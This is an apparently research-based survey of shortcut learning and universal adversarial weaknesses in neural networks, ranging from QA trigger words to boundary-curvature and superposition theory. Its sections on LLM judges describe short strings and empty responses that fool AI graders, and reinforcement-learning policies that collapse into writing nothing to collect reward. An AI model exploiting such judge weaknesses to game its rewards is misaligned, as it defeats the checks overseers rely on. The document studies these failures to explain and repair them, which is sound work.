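Except for "who", the high-PMI words added almost nothing. Some trigger words do fit the data, such as "because", which has the highest PMI of all words that come before the answer to a "why" question, but others never occur near a real answer. PMI also ignores word order, yet shuffling the words around the answer reduced the success of a "why" trigger from 31.6% to 1.7% on average.

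The models may still use a shortcut, but a less simple one. When Wallace and colleagues changed only "new york" to "los angeles" in the trigger, it succeeded 49.2% of the time, at least as often as before. The surrounding words seem to make the model treat whatever they enclose as a place that answers the question. When the researchers cut each question down to its first word, the triggers succeeded every time for "who", "when" and "where", and 96.0% of the time for "why". The word "where?" alone gives no reason to prefer one place over another, yet the model always chose the place in the trigger, even though the paragraphs often name others. This suggests that the models match the type of answer to the question word and look for typical surroundings, a rule that counts of single words can't fully capture.

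### Sentence structure tied to a topic

A list of telling words would also miss a shortcut based on grammar. In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) studied whether language models associate a topic with a sentence structure, meaning a sequence of parts of speech such as adverb, verb, noun, verb.

They took pairs from a database of facts in Wikipedia, such as a city and its country, or a work and its genre. They created the correlation themselves by giving each kind of fact a single sentence structure, and they worded every sentence neutrally. In sentences about a country, for example, they linked the two things only with the phrase "is generally understood to have a fundamental association with". They then fine-tuned versions of OLMo 2, a family of open language models, with 1, 7 and 13 billion parameters on 21,606 examples covering 10,225 subjects.

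The models then had to complete facts in several wordings, some with the topic's own structure and others with the structure of another topic. The table shows the share of correct answers for the instruction-tuned version of the largest model.

| Wording | Topic's own structure | Another topic's structure |
|---|---|---|
| As in training | 0.94 | 0.40 |
| Synonyms | 0.93 | 0.42 |
| Antonyms | 0.93 | 0.56 |
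| Random words with the same parts of speech | 0.13 | 0.24 |
| Paraphrase with a different structure | 0.84 | 0.50 |

When a sentence had the familiar structure, the model gave the same answer whether the sentence asserted the relation or its opposite, so it was following the structure rather than the meaning. Putting the same facts in another topic's structure cut accuracy by about half. The smaller models behaved similarly.

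But structure isn't enough by itself. The paper opens with a model that answers "France" to the nonsense question "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", but that question belongs in the row for random words, where the models were usually wrong. The antonym sentences share many small words with the training sentences, so those words may be part of the cue.

The design also makes some of the loss unavoidable. The neutral wording doesn't specify which fact about Paris the model should supply, so only the structure indicates whether the question is about a country or something else. A model that relies on the structure is doing what it was trained to do. The experiment shows that models readily learn such a correlation when the data contains one, but it provides less evidence about how often this happens by accident.

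Shaib and colleagues also looked for shortcuts that models trained by others had learned by accident. On a sentiment task that was part of OLMo 2's training data, the model's accuracy after some words were replaced with synonyms was 0.85 for familiar structures and 0.48 for the rest. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 0.69 to 0.36, but the researchers call the results for GPT-4o and Llama 4 speculative because they don't know what data those models were trained on. For all these figures, they counted a structure as familiar only if the model had already answered correctly with it. Replacing a few words with synonyms would then tend to preserve the gap in accuracy, whatever its cause.

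### Judges that approve an empty answer

Language models now also grade other models' answers, and such a judge can provide the reward in reinforcement learning. In this training, a model called the policy writes responses, and each reward makes similar responses more likely. The judge reads a question, a reference answer and the policy's response, and decides whether the response matches the reference. The reward is 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no".

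In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) discovered a failure of LLM judges when one of their own training runs collapsed. The policy's responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens and contained only openers such as "Solution" or "Thought process:", but the judge, the open model Qwen2.5-72B, kept approving them. Ordinary training had led the policy to a universal trigger, though nobody had attacked the judge or planted a trigger in its training data.

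Zhao and colleagues then tested ten such responses, including a blank space and single punctuation marks, on five sets of questions. Each response stayed the same while the question and reference answer varied. The table shows how often several judges wrongly approved these responses. The last two columns cover all ten responses and five sets.

| Judge | "Thought process:", questions on many subjects | "Thought process:", school mathematics | Average | Highest |
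|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 73.0% | 88.7% | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 67.0% | 87.8% | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 28.9% | 22.3% | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 11.7% | 24.2% | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 0.5% | 23.8% | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| o1 | 3.4% | 10.8% | 6.0% | 37.3% |

Approval rates differ greatly between judges, and each judge's rate varies too much to be summarized well by a single figure. Claude 4 Sonnet approved "Thought process:" on only 0.5% of the questions in the first column, but approved a blank space on 57.7% of the mathematics problems. All these models date from 2024 and 2025, so the rates may not hold for current judges.

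A judge may have learned to associate certain openers with correct solutions, though Zhao and colleagues did not examine the judges' training data. That association wouldn't explain why a judge approves a blank space. It may do so because it solves the problem itself, finds that the reference answer is right, and never checks that the response contains an answer.

Several of their results fit the second explanation. When they removed the question from the judge's input, leaving nothing to solve, Qwen2.5-72B's average error rate fell from 87.6% to 0.0% on grade-school problems and from 78.7% to 2.8% on harder school mathematics. On a set of open-ended reasoning questions, it fell only from 62.3% to 50.1%. They also had the smaller Qwen2.5-7B reason step by step before judging and took the majority of five verdicts. Its error rate rose from 12.8% to 87.6% on grade-school problems, which it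 can usually solve, but only from 3.9% to 4.2% on competition problems, which are much harder for it.

If this is right, the judge follows a rule like "approve unless the response gives a conflicting answer". That rule works on nearly all ordinary responses, because they contain an answer, but fails on a blank one. This shortcut would come from what the training data lacks rather than from a word that correlates with a label.

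### Twenty thousand wrong answers

To repair the judge, Zhao and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini write solutions to 20,000 questions and kept only the first sentence of each, which usually introduces a solution without giving one. They labeled all of these sentences "no", added them to an existing set of 160,000 graded responses, and fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on the combined set. None of the ten test responses was among the new examples.

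The new judge wrongly approved 0.1% of the test responses on average and 2.9% in the worst case. It still judged ordinary responses well, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.90 for agreement with human graders (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance).

Most of this improvement came from training on ordinary grading, and only a small part came from the new examples. An earlier judge, built from the same Qwen model and trained on the original 160,000 responses alone, already had an average error rate of 1.1%, compared with 12.6% for the unmodified model. The new examples mattered more for the worst-case error rate, which fell from 11.5% to 2.9%.

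The repair also worked on punctuation marks and openers in other languages, although the new examples were full sentences. The judge seems to have learned to reject responses without an answer, not just to recognize certain phrases. This makes it more likely that a gap in the training data caused the weakness, though fine-tuning might also correct a weakness with a different cause.

### Special markers and ordinary words

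Two judges can accept worthless responses at high rates for different reasons. *AdvJudge-Zero* (Li, Wu and Liu, 2025; accepted at NeurIPS 2026) tested a large pool of short strings of a kind that a model might write without being attacked. Its main figures count a question as an error if any string in the pool changes the judge's verdict from "no" to "yes". On that measure, the error rate was above 90% for 22 of 24 combinations of judge and question set.

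For Llama 3.3 70B on one set of mathematics problems, a pool of 936 strings changed the verdict on 99.85% of the questions, but the top-ranked string alone changed it on 32.7%. Across most of the combinations, the median for a single string was 30.3%. Many of the strings are therefore fairly universal by themselves, but far less so than the pool, so the pool's success rate is not evidence of a single universal trigger.

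To find out what kind of string was responsible, Li and colleagues removed every string that contained a special marker from the chat format, the name of a role such as "assistant", or a word like "answer" or "yes". The table compares two judges: Omni-Judge, a specialized grader built on Llama 3, and Qwen3-30B, a general model. Each rate is the share of questions for which at least one string in the pool succeeded.

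| Test | Omni-Judge | Qwen3-30B |
|---|---|---|
| String replaces the response, all strings | 30.4% | 98.3% |
| String replaces the response, ordinary text only | 1.4% | 94.5% |
| String follows a wrong answer | 58.1% | 23.0% |

For Omni-Judge, nearly all the effect came from the special text. This suggests that the cause is how language models learn to treat the markers of a conversation, rather than a shortcut about what correct solutions look like. For Qwen3-30B, the effect barely depended on such text. It approved a response containing only the word "Okay" and a comma on 50% to 87% of the questions, depending on the set.

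The last row used larger pools for Omni-Judge than the first two, so its Omni-Judge figures aren't directly comparable with theirs. Without an added string, the judges approved at most 2% of the wrong answers. Qwen3-30B still rejected most wrong answers when a string followed them, although it approved almost any string that stood alone. This fits a judge that approves a response unless it contains a conflicting answer. Omni-Judge often approved a wrong answer followed by a string, so in its case the string had to outweigh other content.

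Omni-Judge also shows that both kinds of adversarial failure can occur in one model. The universal strings in the table came from other models and are typical of the text those models produce. When Li and colleagues searched Omni-Judge's own likely outputs, they found 526 strings that changed a verdict, but 491 of these contained a reference answer, so approval could be correct. Each of the remaining 35 worked on only one question.

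The two studies report conflicting results for Omni-Judge. Zhao and colleagues found that it approved a blank response to 49.4% of their school mathematics problems. Li and colleagues tested the same ten responses and found that all ten together succeeded on 0.01% of the problems from that source. The difference may come from how each team worded the judge's instructions and read its verdict. Until someone resolves it, the finding that Omni-Judge is vulnerable only to special text depends on one experimental setup.

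### Training runs that collapsed

A string that causes a judge to make errors in a test matters for training only if a policy starts writing it. To see whether this happens, Li and colleagues trained a policy with half a billion parameters on mathematics problems, using Qwen3-30B as the judge. They did not show the policy any of their strings. They called a run collapsed if the judge wrongly approved at least 200 of its 8,000 responses.

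They compared the original judge with a hardened one fine-tuned on 10,000 examples. Half were correct answers in untidy formats. The other half were wrong answers, bare strings from the pool, and strings inside plausible solutions.

| Problems | Collapsed runs, original judge | Collapsed runs, hardened judge |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (high school) | 5 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| GSM8K (grade school) | 3 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

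The original judge wrongly approved 13,190 responses over the 20 runs, and 88% of them were empty. The policy had learned to earn a reward by writing nothing, whatever the question. Geirhos and colleagues describe similar cases in reinforcement learning, such as a program that avoided losing at Tetris by pausing the game.

For the policy, this behavior passes all three tests. Its training rewarded empty responses, it came to produce them regardless of the question, and changing the reward prevented the collapse. It is less certain whether the judge's weakness is also a shortcut, because neither study of judges measured correlations in the judges' training data.

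How often runs collapse depends on both the policy and the judge. With a policy of seven billion parameters and the same original judge, three runs produced 96, 164 and 191 wrong approvals, so none reached the threshold of 200. All five runs with General-Verifier, a judge that writes out its reasoning first, collapsed. When a response broke off before reaching an answer, this judge often supplied one itself and then approved it. Yet the pool of strings had changed its verdict on less than 4% of the questions in every set. No runs with Omni-Judge collapsed, even without hardening, because the small policy never began to write the special text that judge is vulnerable to.

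Hardening could teach the judge a shortcut, such as rejecting any response that contains a familiar string. Li and colleagues checked for this by giving the hardened Omni-Judge wrong answers without any such string, and it approved only 0.07% of them on one set of problems. This is weak evidence against a shortcut, because the original judge also rejected nearly all such answers. A more informative test would add the strings to correct answers and check whether the judge still approves them. Empty responses are better evidence, at least for Qwen3-30B, because they contain no string to recognize. Wrong approvals of them still fell from 11,594 to 74 after hardening. In one GSM8K run with a hardened judge, the policy ended up writing nothing, but the judge wrongly approved only 68 of that run's 8,000 responses.

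A repair may also cover only the kinds of string in its training examples. When Li and colleagues trained Omni-Judge to resist strings found on models from its own family, its error rate on those strings fell from 99.1% to 0.0%, but its error rate on strings found on other model families rose from 30.4% to 32.3%. Most of the remaining failures came from one type of string, an imitation of the line that introduces the reference answer, which was almost absent from the training examples. When they sorted the same training strings into nine types and gave each type equal weight, the error rate on strings from other families fell to 10.0%.

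## Why ordinary training leaves shared weak directions

A network can have a universal weakness even when its training data contains none of the unintended regularities that shortcuts depend on. Most explanations of adversarial examples show why a small change can push any given input across a decision boundary, but, as *A Survey On Universal Adversarial Attack* (2021) points out, they do not easily extend to one change that works on many inputs. A single change can do this only if the weak directions at different inputs have something in common.

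Researchers have studied shared weak directions through the shape of the decision boundary, the solutions that gradient descent tends to find, and the overlap between features when a network stores more features than it has dimensions. Work on the boundary describes trained networks, while the other two lines of work try to explain why training produces networks with these directions.

### Boundaries that curve around many inputs

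Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2017) started from r(x), the shortest perturbation that takes an input x to the boundary. This perturbation meets the boundary at a right angle. They set the length of every r(x) to 1 to keep the formulas simple.

Suppose first that the boundary near each input is flat, and that the shortest perturbations for all inputs lie in a space of only m dimensions. They proved that there is then a common vector v, with

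length of v ≤ √(2.718 · m) / δ

such that either adding or subtracting v changes the label of at least a share 1 − δ of the inputs. The bound grows with √m, whereas the length that random noise needs grows with the square root of the number of input dimensions. For a linear classifier with L classes, m is at most L − 1. A short common vector therefore always exists if there are far fewer classes than pixels. In deep networks, however, the shortest perturbations span many more dimensions than there are classes, and the bound is too loose to explain patterns as faint as those found on photographs.

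Their theorem for curved boundaries does not require the shortest perturbations to resemble each other. A boundary curves positively around an input if it bends around it, like the wall of a round room around a person inside. A sideways step, at right angles to the shortest path, then also reaches the boundary eventually. If x is at a distance of 1 from a circular boundary of radius R, the sideways distance is

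√(R² − (R − 1)²) = √(2R − 1)

which is about 4.4 for R = 10. Next to a flat boundary, a sideways step never reaches it.

The condition is that some space of m dimensions exists in which, around almost every input, the boundary has a positive curvature of at least κ along most directions. Let β be the largest share of directions that may lack this curvature. Then there is a vector v, with

length of v ≤ √(2 · ln(2/δ) / m) / κ + 1/√κ

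that changes the label of at least a share 1 − δ − β of the inputs. The stronger the curvature, the shorter the vector. The proof also shows how to find one, because random vectors from this space should work.

Curvature makes a universal perturbation possible, though it must be several times longer than the input-specific ones. In the earlier example, points lie on a sphere in 100 dimensions, each 0.1 inside a spherical boundary. Shifting them all by 0.2 in the same direction moved almost none across, but a shift of 0.6 moves about 94% across, because the boundary curves into the path of points that move sideways. If the boundary near each point were flat and faced in a random direction, the 0.6 shift would move only about 5% across.

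If a decision boundary is a sphere, every direction works equally well for an attack, so random noise would be enough. But the boundaries of deep networks curve strongly in a few directions and hardly at all in most others.

### Measurements on trained networks

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues tested the condition on LeNet, a small network trained on the CIFAR-10 photographs. For each of 100 training images, they measured the boundary's curvature at the point nearest the image. They then averaged the results and kept the directions with the largest average curvature. The boundary also had positive average curvature along these directions around 1,000 images they had not used in the calculation.

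They then drew random vectors from this space and scaled them to a fifth of the length at which random noise changes the labels of most images. When the space had few dimensions, the vectors changed the labels of nearly 85% of unseen images. The original procedure for computing universal perturbations achieved a similar rate but needed at least 2,000 training images. Random vectors from the space of shortest perturbations, the choice that follows from the flat theorem, changed far fewer labels.

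In the reverse check, the patterns that the original procedure had produced for LeNet and CaffeNet also lay along strongly curved directions of the decision boundary, even though that procedure does not use curvature. In slices taken along random directions, the boundary was nearly flat.

This also explains why retraining a network on its own universal patterns helped so little. Random vectors from the curved space were nearly orthogonal (cosine similarity below 0.1), so a network that resists several of them can still be vulnerable to the rest. LeNet's curved space also shared some directions with the curved space of another network trained on the same photographs, which would explain why the patterns transfer between networks.

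The theorem is proved, but the measurements only make its condition plausible, because they are averages over images and directions, and the theorem requires sufficient curvature around almost every image. The 85% success rate is better evidence because it comes from testing a prediction about which vectors will work.

Neither result explains why training produces these directions. Jetley and colleagues partly answered this by finding that networks rely on the same directions to tell classes apart. Zhang and colleagues attribute the effect to strong features that the pattern contains regardless of the image, and their explanation doesn't involve the decision boundary.

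### What gradient descent prefers

Many settings of a large network's weights fit the same training data. A training method's tendency to reach some of these settings rather than others is called its implicit bias. Researchers usually credit this bias with networks' good performance on new data. *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (Frei, Vardi and colleagues, 2023) proved that, under certain conditions, it also produces a weakness shared across inputs.

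Their network has a single hidden layer of neurons:

N(x) = v₁ · max(0, w₁·x + b₁) + v₂ · max(0, w₂·x + b₂) + …

The sign of N(x) is the predicted label, +1 or −1. The function max(0, ·), called a ReLU, makes a neuron output zero until its input passes a threshold. The analysis covers gradient flow, an idealized version of gradient descent with infinitely small steps.

Earlier theorems had established where gradient flow leads in such networks. Once the average loss on n training examples falls below 1/n, the network labels all of them correctly. The weights then keep growing, but their direction settles on a candidate solution to this problem:

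make the weights as small as possible, with yᵢ · N(xᵢ) ≥ 1 for every training example xᵢ with label yᵢ

"Candidate" means the weights meet the standard first-order conditions for a solution, although a better solution may exist. One of these conditions makes each neuron's weight vector a weighted sum of training inputs. Frei and colleagues could therefore study the end of training without following it step by step.

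Their data consists of k clusters in d dimensions. The cluster centers have length √d and are nearly at right angles to one another, each cluster has one label, and the noise around a center has a standard deviation σ of at most 1 in each dimension. If d is large enough and the training set contains at least k · (ln d)² examples, two things hold with high probability:

- Generalization: the network mislabels at most a small share ε of new examples, however many neurons it has.
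- Universal weakness: there is a vector z, no longer than a constant times √(d/k), such that moving each new example x to x − y·z flips the network's output for at least a share 1 − ε of them. The constant depends on how evenly the two labels divide the clusters.

The vector z is a multiple of y₁μ₁ + y₂μ₂ + … + yₖμₖ, where μⱼ is the center of cluster j and yⱼ is its label. Only its sign depends on the example, which makes the direction universal. The theorem also predicts transfer, because z doesn't depend on the network and so works against every two-layer network that gradient flow could reach from this data.

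The sign of a fixed vector affects its success rate. As with a straight boundary, the vector flips the model's predictions for almost all inputs with one label but not for those with the other.

A network could avoid this weakness, because clusters with different labels are far apart. Frei and colleagues construct a two-layer network that classifies the same data correctly and withstands any perturbation shorter than √d/8. If the clusters are tight, a classifier that copies the label of the nearest training example would also be far more robust than the trained network.

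*Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* (Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir, 2022) had earlier proved a similar result for perturbations of the training examples. That result requires the examples to be nearly at right angles to one another, so there must be fewer examples than dimensions. The later theorem covers new examples and much larger training sets.

### One hundred clusters and one short shift

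Frei and colleagues explain their result by comparison with a linear model, and some numbers make the comparison concrete. Let d = 10,000 and k = 100, with 50 clusters for each label. The centers then have length 100. Suppose that they are exactly at right angles and that the noise is negligible. The linear model's weight vector is

w = (y₁μ₁ + y₂μ₂ + … + y₁₀₀μ₁₀₀) / 10,000

and its length is √(100 · 100²) / 10,000 = 0.1. The score of the center μⱼ is

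w·μⱼ = yⱼ · 100² / 10,000 = yⱼ

so the model labels every cluster correctly, with a margin of 1. The score changes by at most 0.1 for each unit of movement. A shift of 10 in the worst direction therefore reduces the margin to zero, and any longer shift flips the label.

A shift of 1 along each of the 100 cluster directions has a total length of 10, which is small compared with the distance of 141 between any two centers. For an input at the center of a +1 cluster, the component along its own cluster's direction falls from 100 to 99, which still adds 0.99 to the score. Its components along the other 99 directions change from 0 to 1 or −1, whichever lowers the score, and each subtracts 0.01. The total is 0.99 − 99 · 0.01 = 0, so the small contributions from the other directions cancel the large one, even though the input is still very close to its own cluster's center. The same shift lowers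 the score to 0 at the center of every +1 cluster.

The robust network has one neuron per cluster, which computes

max(0, 4μⱼ·x / 10,000 − 2)

and votes for the cluster's label yⱼ. At the center of cluster j, this neuron has the value 4 − 2 = 2. All the others are silent, because their inputs are −2. Their thresholds discard faint traces. Silencing the active neuron takes a shift of 50 against its cluster's direction, and activating any other neuron takes a shift of 50 toward that neuron's cluster. No perturbation shorter than 50 can flip the output, so this network is at least five times as robust as the linear model.

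A ReLU network could in principle use its thresholds in the same way, but Frei and colleagues prove that gradient flow doesn't train it to do so. Although the trained network is not linear, it remains sensitive to the directions of all k clusters near almost every input. More clusters give more traces to add up, so the length of z shrinks as k grows. In the example, which has only four clusters, the linear model would also need a shift of 50.

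A network trained on such data provably generalizes to new examples but still has a universal weakness. Each cluster's direction is a reliable sign of its label, so the network has not learned a misleading cue. Its only failure is not learning that each input belongs to a single cluster.

### Neurons that learn averages

The theorem of Frei and colleagues does not determine what individual neurons learn. *Feature Averaging* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) derives this for clusters exactly at right angles, using ordinary gradient descent from small initial weights for a finite number of steps. The weights of every neuron that pushes the output toward +1 end up close to a multiple of the average of all the +1 centers, and the weights of every neuron that pushes it toward −1 end up close to a multiple of the average of the −1 centers. The network therefore behaves as if it had two neurons, however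 many it has. It labels almost all new examples correctly, but perturbations of a length proportional to √(d/k) can make it fail on almost all of them.

With only two labels, training does not require the network to distinguish clusters that share a label. Li and colleagues therefore label each example with its cluster, train a network to recognize all k clusters, and then add up the probabilities of the clusters that belong to each original label. Each neuron in this network learns a single cluster center. The resulting two-label classifier withstands perturbations of length proportional to √d, which is the best possible up to a constant factor.

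Finer labels alone do not guarantee this result. Li and colleagues construct another network that classifies the clusters correctly, with almost no loss, but is about as fragile as the averaging network. Each of its neurons responds to its own cluster's center plus the sum of all centers with the same binary label. Gradient descent does not converge to this solution, so its implicit bias improves robustness with k labels, although it harms robustness with two.

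The experiments agree with the theory. Li and colleagues merged the ten classes of CIFAR-10 into two groups of five and trained new final layers on the features of an existing network. Neurons trained with two labels responded about equally to all five classes in their group, while those trained with ten labels each responded mainly to one class. When they trained complete networks from scratch, the networks trained with ten labels resisted attacks on the two-group task better than those trained with two. The same was true when the task was to tell odd from even handwritten digits.

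These attacks were input-specific, so the experiments do not directly show that finer labels remove universal perturbations. Finer labels are unlikely to be a complete remedy, because Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues first found universal perturbations for networks trained on 1,000 classes. One possible reason these networks were still vulnerable is that a single class of photographs contains many clusters, such as views of the same animal from different sides.

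### A different kind of neuron

Changing the neurons can have the same effect as changing the labels. Min and Vidal (2024), in *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?*, replaced the ReLU with

max(0, w·x)ᵖ / |w|ᵖ⁻¹

where |w| is the length of w. With p = 1 this is an ordinary ReLU without a threshold term. A higher p weakens a neuron's response to inputs that point only slightly in its direction.

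They compared a classifier whose neurons have learned the two averages with one that has a neuron for each center. At the scale of the 100-cluster example above, the averaging classifier fails at a shift of just over 10. The one with a neuron per center, with p of at least 2, withstands shifts of up to about 71. That is half the distance between two centers, so no classifier could do better on all clusters.

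The example shows why. After the shift of 10, an input from a +1 cluster has 0.99 of its original strength along its own direction. It also has strength 0.01 along the direction of each of the 50 clusters labeled −1, and −0.01 along the direction of each of the other 49 clusters labeled +1. In the averaging classifier, the evidence for +1 is 0.99 − 49 · 0.01 = 0.5 and the evidence for −1 is 50 · 0.01 = 0.5, so the two tie. With a neuron for each cluster and p = 3, the evidence for +1 is 0.99³ ≈ 0.97 and the evidence for −1 is 50 · 0.01³ = 0.00005.

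Min and Vidal proved how robust these two classifiers are, but only conjectured that training leads to the averaging one when p = 1 and the robust one when p is 3 or somewhat more. In support, they analyzed early training on simplified data and found that neurons close to the average direction stay close to it when p = 1, while neurons that start some way from it don't get closer when p ≥ 3. Networks they trained on ten clusters in 1,000 dimensions also came close to the predicted classifiers.

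Li and colleagues later proved the ReLU half of the conjecture in their own setting. Smorodinsky, Gimpelson and Safran (2026) report in *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks* that Min and Vidal have also proved that gradient flow finds robust solutions with the new neurons.

Min and Vidal trained networks on real data to tell odd from even digits. A higher p made the networks more robust and slightly more accurate. But the networks' neurons did not learn individual digits, so the improvement may not come from the mechanism in the theory.

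### How far the two-layer results reach

All these theorems concern networks with one hidden layer and data so well separated that a straight boundary could divide the two labels. Frei and colleagues expect their results to hold for many more clusters than they can prove, and leave open whether the results extend to other architectures.

The proofs also require very high dimensions. The condition in Frei and colleagues' proof holds only above about 1.4 million dimensions when there are two clusters and the noise is the largest they allow, σ = 1. A color photograph 224 pixels square has about 150,000 dimensions. Li and colleagues require d to be at least proportional to k¹⁰, which is ten billion times some constant for ten clusters. Yet they observed the same averaging in an experiment with ten clusters and 3,072 dimensions, so the effect evidently extends beyond the conditions of their proof.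 Li and colleagues say they did not try to make these conditions as weak as possible.

Another limitation is that Frei and colleagues describe where training would end if it continued forever, and real networks may stop far from there. Smorodinsky and colleagues show how slow the approach can be in a network of two neurons that must separate the points −1 and +1 on a line. The most robust threshold is 0. Gradient descent approaches it, but for almost all initial weights the remaining distance shrinks only in proportion to 1/ln t, where t is the number of steps. At that rate, the distance left after a thousand steps is halved after a million steps and halved again after a trillion. In this case, a network that stops training early is less robust than the limit it was approaching. This objection applies less to the work of Li and colleagues, who prove that averaging occurs after a finite number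 of steps.

The curvature measurements raise a more specific doubt. In a network that has learned the two averages, the boundary near the data is flat and faces the same way everywhere, which is the simplest case of the flat theorem (m = 1). But on LeNet, the flat account predicted universal perturbations poorly, and the curved one predicted them well. So although the cluster theorems prove that ordinary training can leave a universal weakness in a network that generalizes, they do not establish that the patterns that work on photographs arise in this way.

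### More features than dimensions

A network often has to represent more features than it has dimensions. For example, ResNet-18, a common image classifier, computes scores for 1,000 ImageNet classes from only 512 numbers. Representing more features than dimensions is called superposition. It works because few features are present in any one input, but the features' directions cannot all be at right angles, so reading one feature also picks up traces of others.

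Suppose 100 features share 20 dimensions, and each overlaps with every other by about 0.2, where 1 would mean they point in the same direction. If the features did not overlap, a perturbation of length 1 could change a feature's reading by at most 1. Because they do, the perturbation can also act through the other 99 features, so the largest change becomes √(1 + 99 · 0.2²) ≈ 2.2.

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested whether overlap between features causes adversarial failures. They trained 30 toy networks to compress 100 features into 20 numbers and then reconstruct them. Such networks store more features when the features are rarer, so they varied the rarity across networks. They then attacked each input with a perturbation a tenth as long as the average input. Vulnerability rose with the number of features per dimension, except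 for a dip where the features formed pairs pointing in opposite directions. The correlation between vulnerability and features per dimension was about 0.99 when the attacks were calculated from the networks' weights, as in earlier work on such toy networks.

They then tested the reverse causal direction. Adversarial training made the toy networks more robust and reduced the number of features per dimension. In one pair they compared closely, features overlapped about twice as much on average in the ordinary network as in the robust one.

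These toy experiments are good evidence of a causal link, although making features rarer changes the test inputs as well as the network. Gorton and Lewis argue that the change in inputs should make the networks look more robust, and so hide part of the effect.

The evidence from real networks is weaker. Nobody can yet set the amount of superposition in a network like ResNet-18, so Gorton and Lewis tested only whether adversarial training reduces it. Because they could not measure superposition directly, they trained sparse autoencoders, which try to reconstruct a layer's activity from a few features at a time. The reconstructions were more accurate for more robust networks, which they take as a sign of less superposition. But activity that varies in fewer directions would also be easier to reconstruct. The results support a narrower claim than the paper's title, and Gorton and Lewis say that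 other causes may contribute.

### When overlap is enough

In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026) designed a task that let them check whether a perturbation had changed the right answer. Each input lists amounts of evidence for k classes, and the right answer is the class with the most evidence in total. A linear network compresses the input into m numbers, then computes a score for each class from them.

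When m equaled k, the classes could have separate directions, and none of 1,000 attempts changed the network's answer without also changing the correct answer. When m was smaller than k, attacks did change only the network's answer, and their directions closely matched those calculated from the overlaps (average cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97). In this task, overlap alone is enough to create adversarial examples.

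Stevinson and colleagues also trained vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of small patches, with a narrow layer just before the class scores. An attack that made a model classify a truck as a car also changed the scores of unrelated classes, such as horse and ship. When ten CIFAR-10 classes shared two dimensions, the overlaps between the classes' directions predicted these side effects well, with a correlation of 0.89. With ten dimensions, the correlation fell to 0.16, yet attacks still succeeded. Heavy overlap influences how an attack works, but a network can be vulnerable with little overlap. The researchers therefore call superposition sufficient but not necessary for vulnerability.

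Ordinary training can produce this kind of crowding without a narrow layer. Developers often add weight decay, a penalty on large weights. As Stevinson and colleagues increased the penalty, the number of dimensions the network effectively used fell from 29 to 6, and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79.

### Does overlap make a perturbation universal?

Both papers on superposition focus on attacks computed for individual inputs. Gorton and Lewis list six facts about adversarial examples that superposition could explain, but the existence of universal perturbations is not one of them. Whether overlap predicts universal failures therefore has to be inferred.

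In the linear network of Stevinson and colleagues, the best perturbation for turning class s into class t is proportional to

Aᵀ(wₜ − wₛ)

where A is the matrix that compresses the input, and wₛ and wₜ are the weights that compute the two classes' scores. The input does not appear in the formula. One perturbation therefore shifts the balance between the two scores by the same amount for every input of class s, and flips all those whose margin is small enough. This implies a universal perturbation for each pair of classes.

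However, the perturbation is universal because the network is linear, not because of the overlap. The linear classifier of handwritten 3s and 7s also had one best direction for each digit. The overlap explains why the perturbation can change the network's answer without adding enough real evidence to change the correct answer.

In a network with thresholds, the active neurons differ from input to input, and so do the overlaps that a perturbation can exploit. Overlap therefore predicts input-specific failures, but it predicts universal ones only if the same overlaps matter for most inputs. This is most plausible in the last layer, where every input passes through the same class weights, but a single perturbation would still have to produce a similar change there whatever the image shows.

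How the patterns look doesn't fit well either. Gorton and Lewis argue that adversarial perturbations look like noise because they act through many unrelated features. That describes input-specific perturbations, but the universal ones that Park and colleagues computed contained recognizable parts of birds and cars.

Superposition and feature averaging both make a network add up many weak signals, but changing the network's width or labels should affect them differently. Superposition occurs when a network represents more features than it has dimensions, so adding dimensions should reduce it. Averaging occurs however many neurons the network has. Finer labels prevent averaging in the theory of Li and colleagues, but they also give the network more classes to represent in the same number of dimensions. Stevinson and colleagues found that adding classes at a fixed width made the network less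 robust. Measuring the success rate of universal perturbations while varying the width and the number of labels separately would help show whether superposition or averaging is responsible for the shared weak directions.

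## Control signals that language models learn to obey

Averaging and overlap during training create shared weak directions as a side effect. Developers of language models also create shared directions on purpose, because they want certain tokens to have the same effect in every conversation. A control signal is a token or internal direction that sets the model's behavior in the same way regardless of the rest of the input. If another string produces the same internal state, it should work on most inputs for the same reason.

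### Signals meant to work everywhere

Chat-template tokens separate messages and mark each message's role, such as system, user or assistant. The last of these tokens open the assistant's turn. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), every stage of training that turns a general text predictor into an assistant uses this format, so the same few markers appear whatever the conversation is about.

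The markers are reserved tokens with their own entries in the vocabulary, so a model can tell them apart from the same characters typed as ordinary text. *Same Bytes, Different Authority* (2026) found that in three of four model families, the reserved tokens had much more authority than the identical characters.

Some models also have a switch for reasoning. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes how developers taught one model to reason at length before answering or to answer directly. They put one of two short flags in the user or system message and paired it with a response whose reasoning passage was full or empty, depending on the flag. The direct answers covered coding, mathematics, translation, creative writing, role-playing and other tasks. In longer conversations, the developers inserted several flags at random and trained the model to follow the last one.

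Software can also turn reasoning off without a flag, by inserting an empty reasoning passage at the start of the reply. According to *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts* (2026), this empty passage is the only difference between the inputs for Qwen3's reasoning and non-reasoning modes. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), which describes another model, reports that explicit flags were more reliable than such changes to the template.

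Even after a model is trained to obey a control signal, its response still depends partly on the context. *Thinking Inertia* (2026) tested Qwen3 models with reasoning turned off. The models mostly gave just an answer to yes-or-no questions, but they often still wrote out some reasoning for multiple-choice and open-ended questions.

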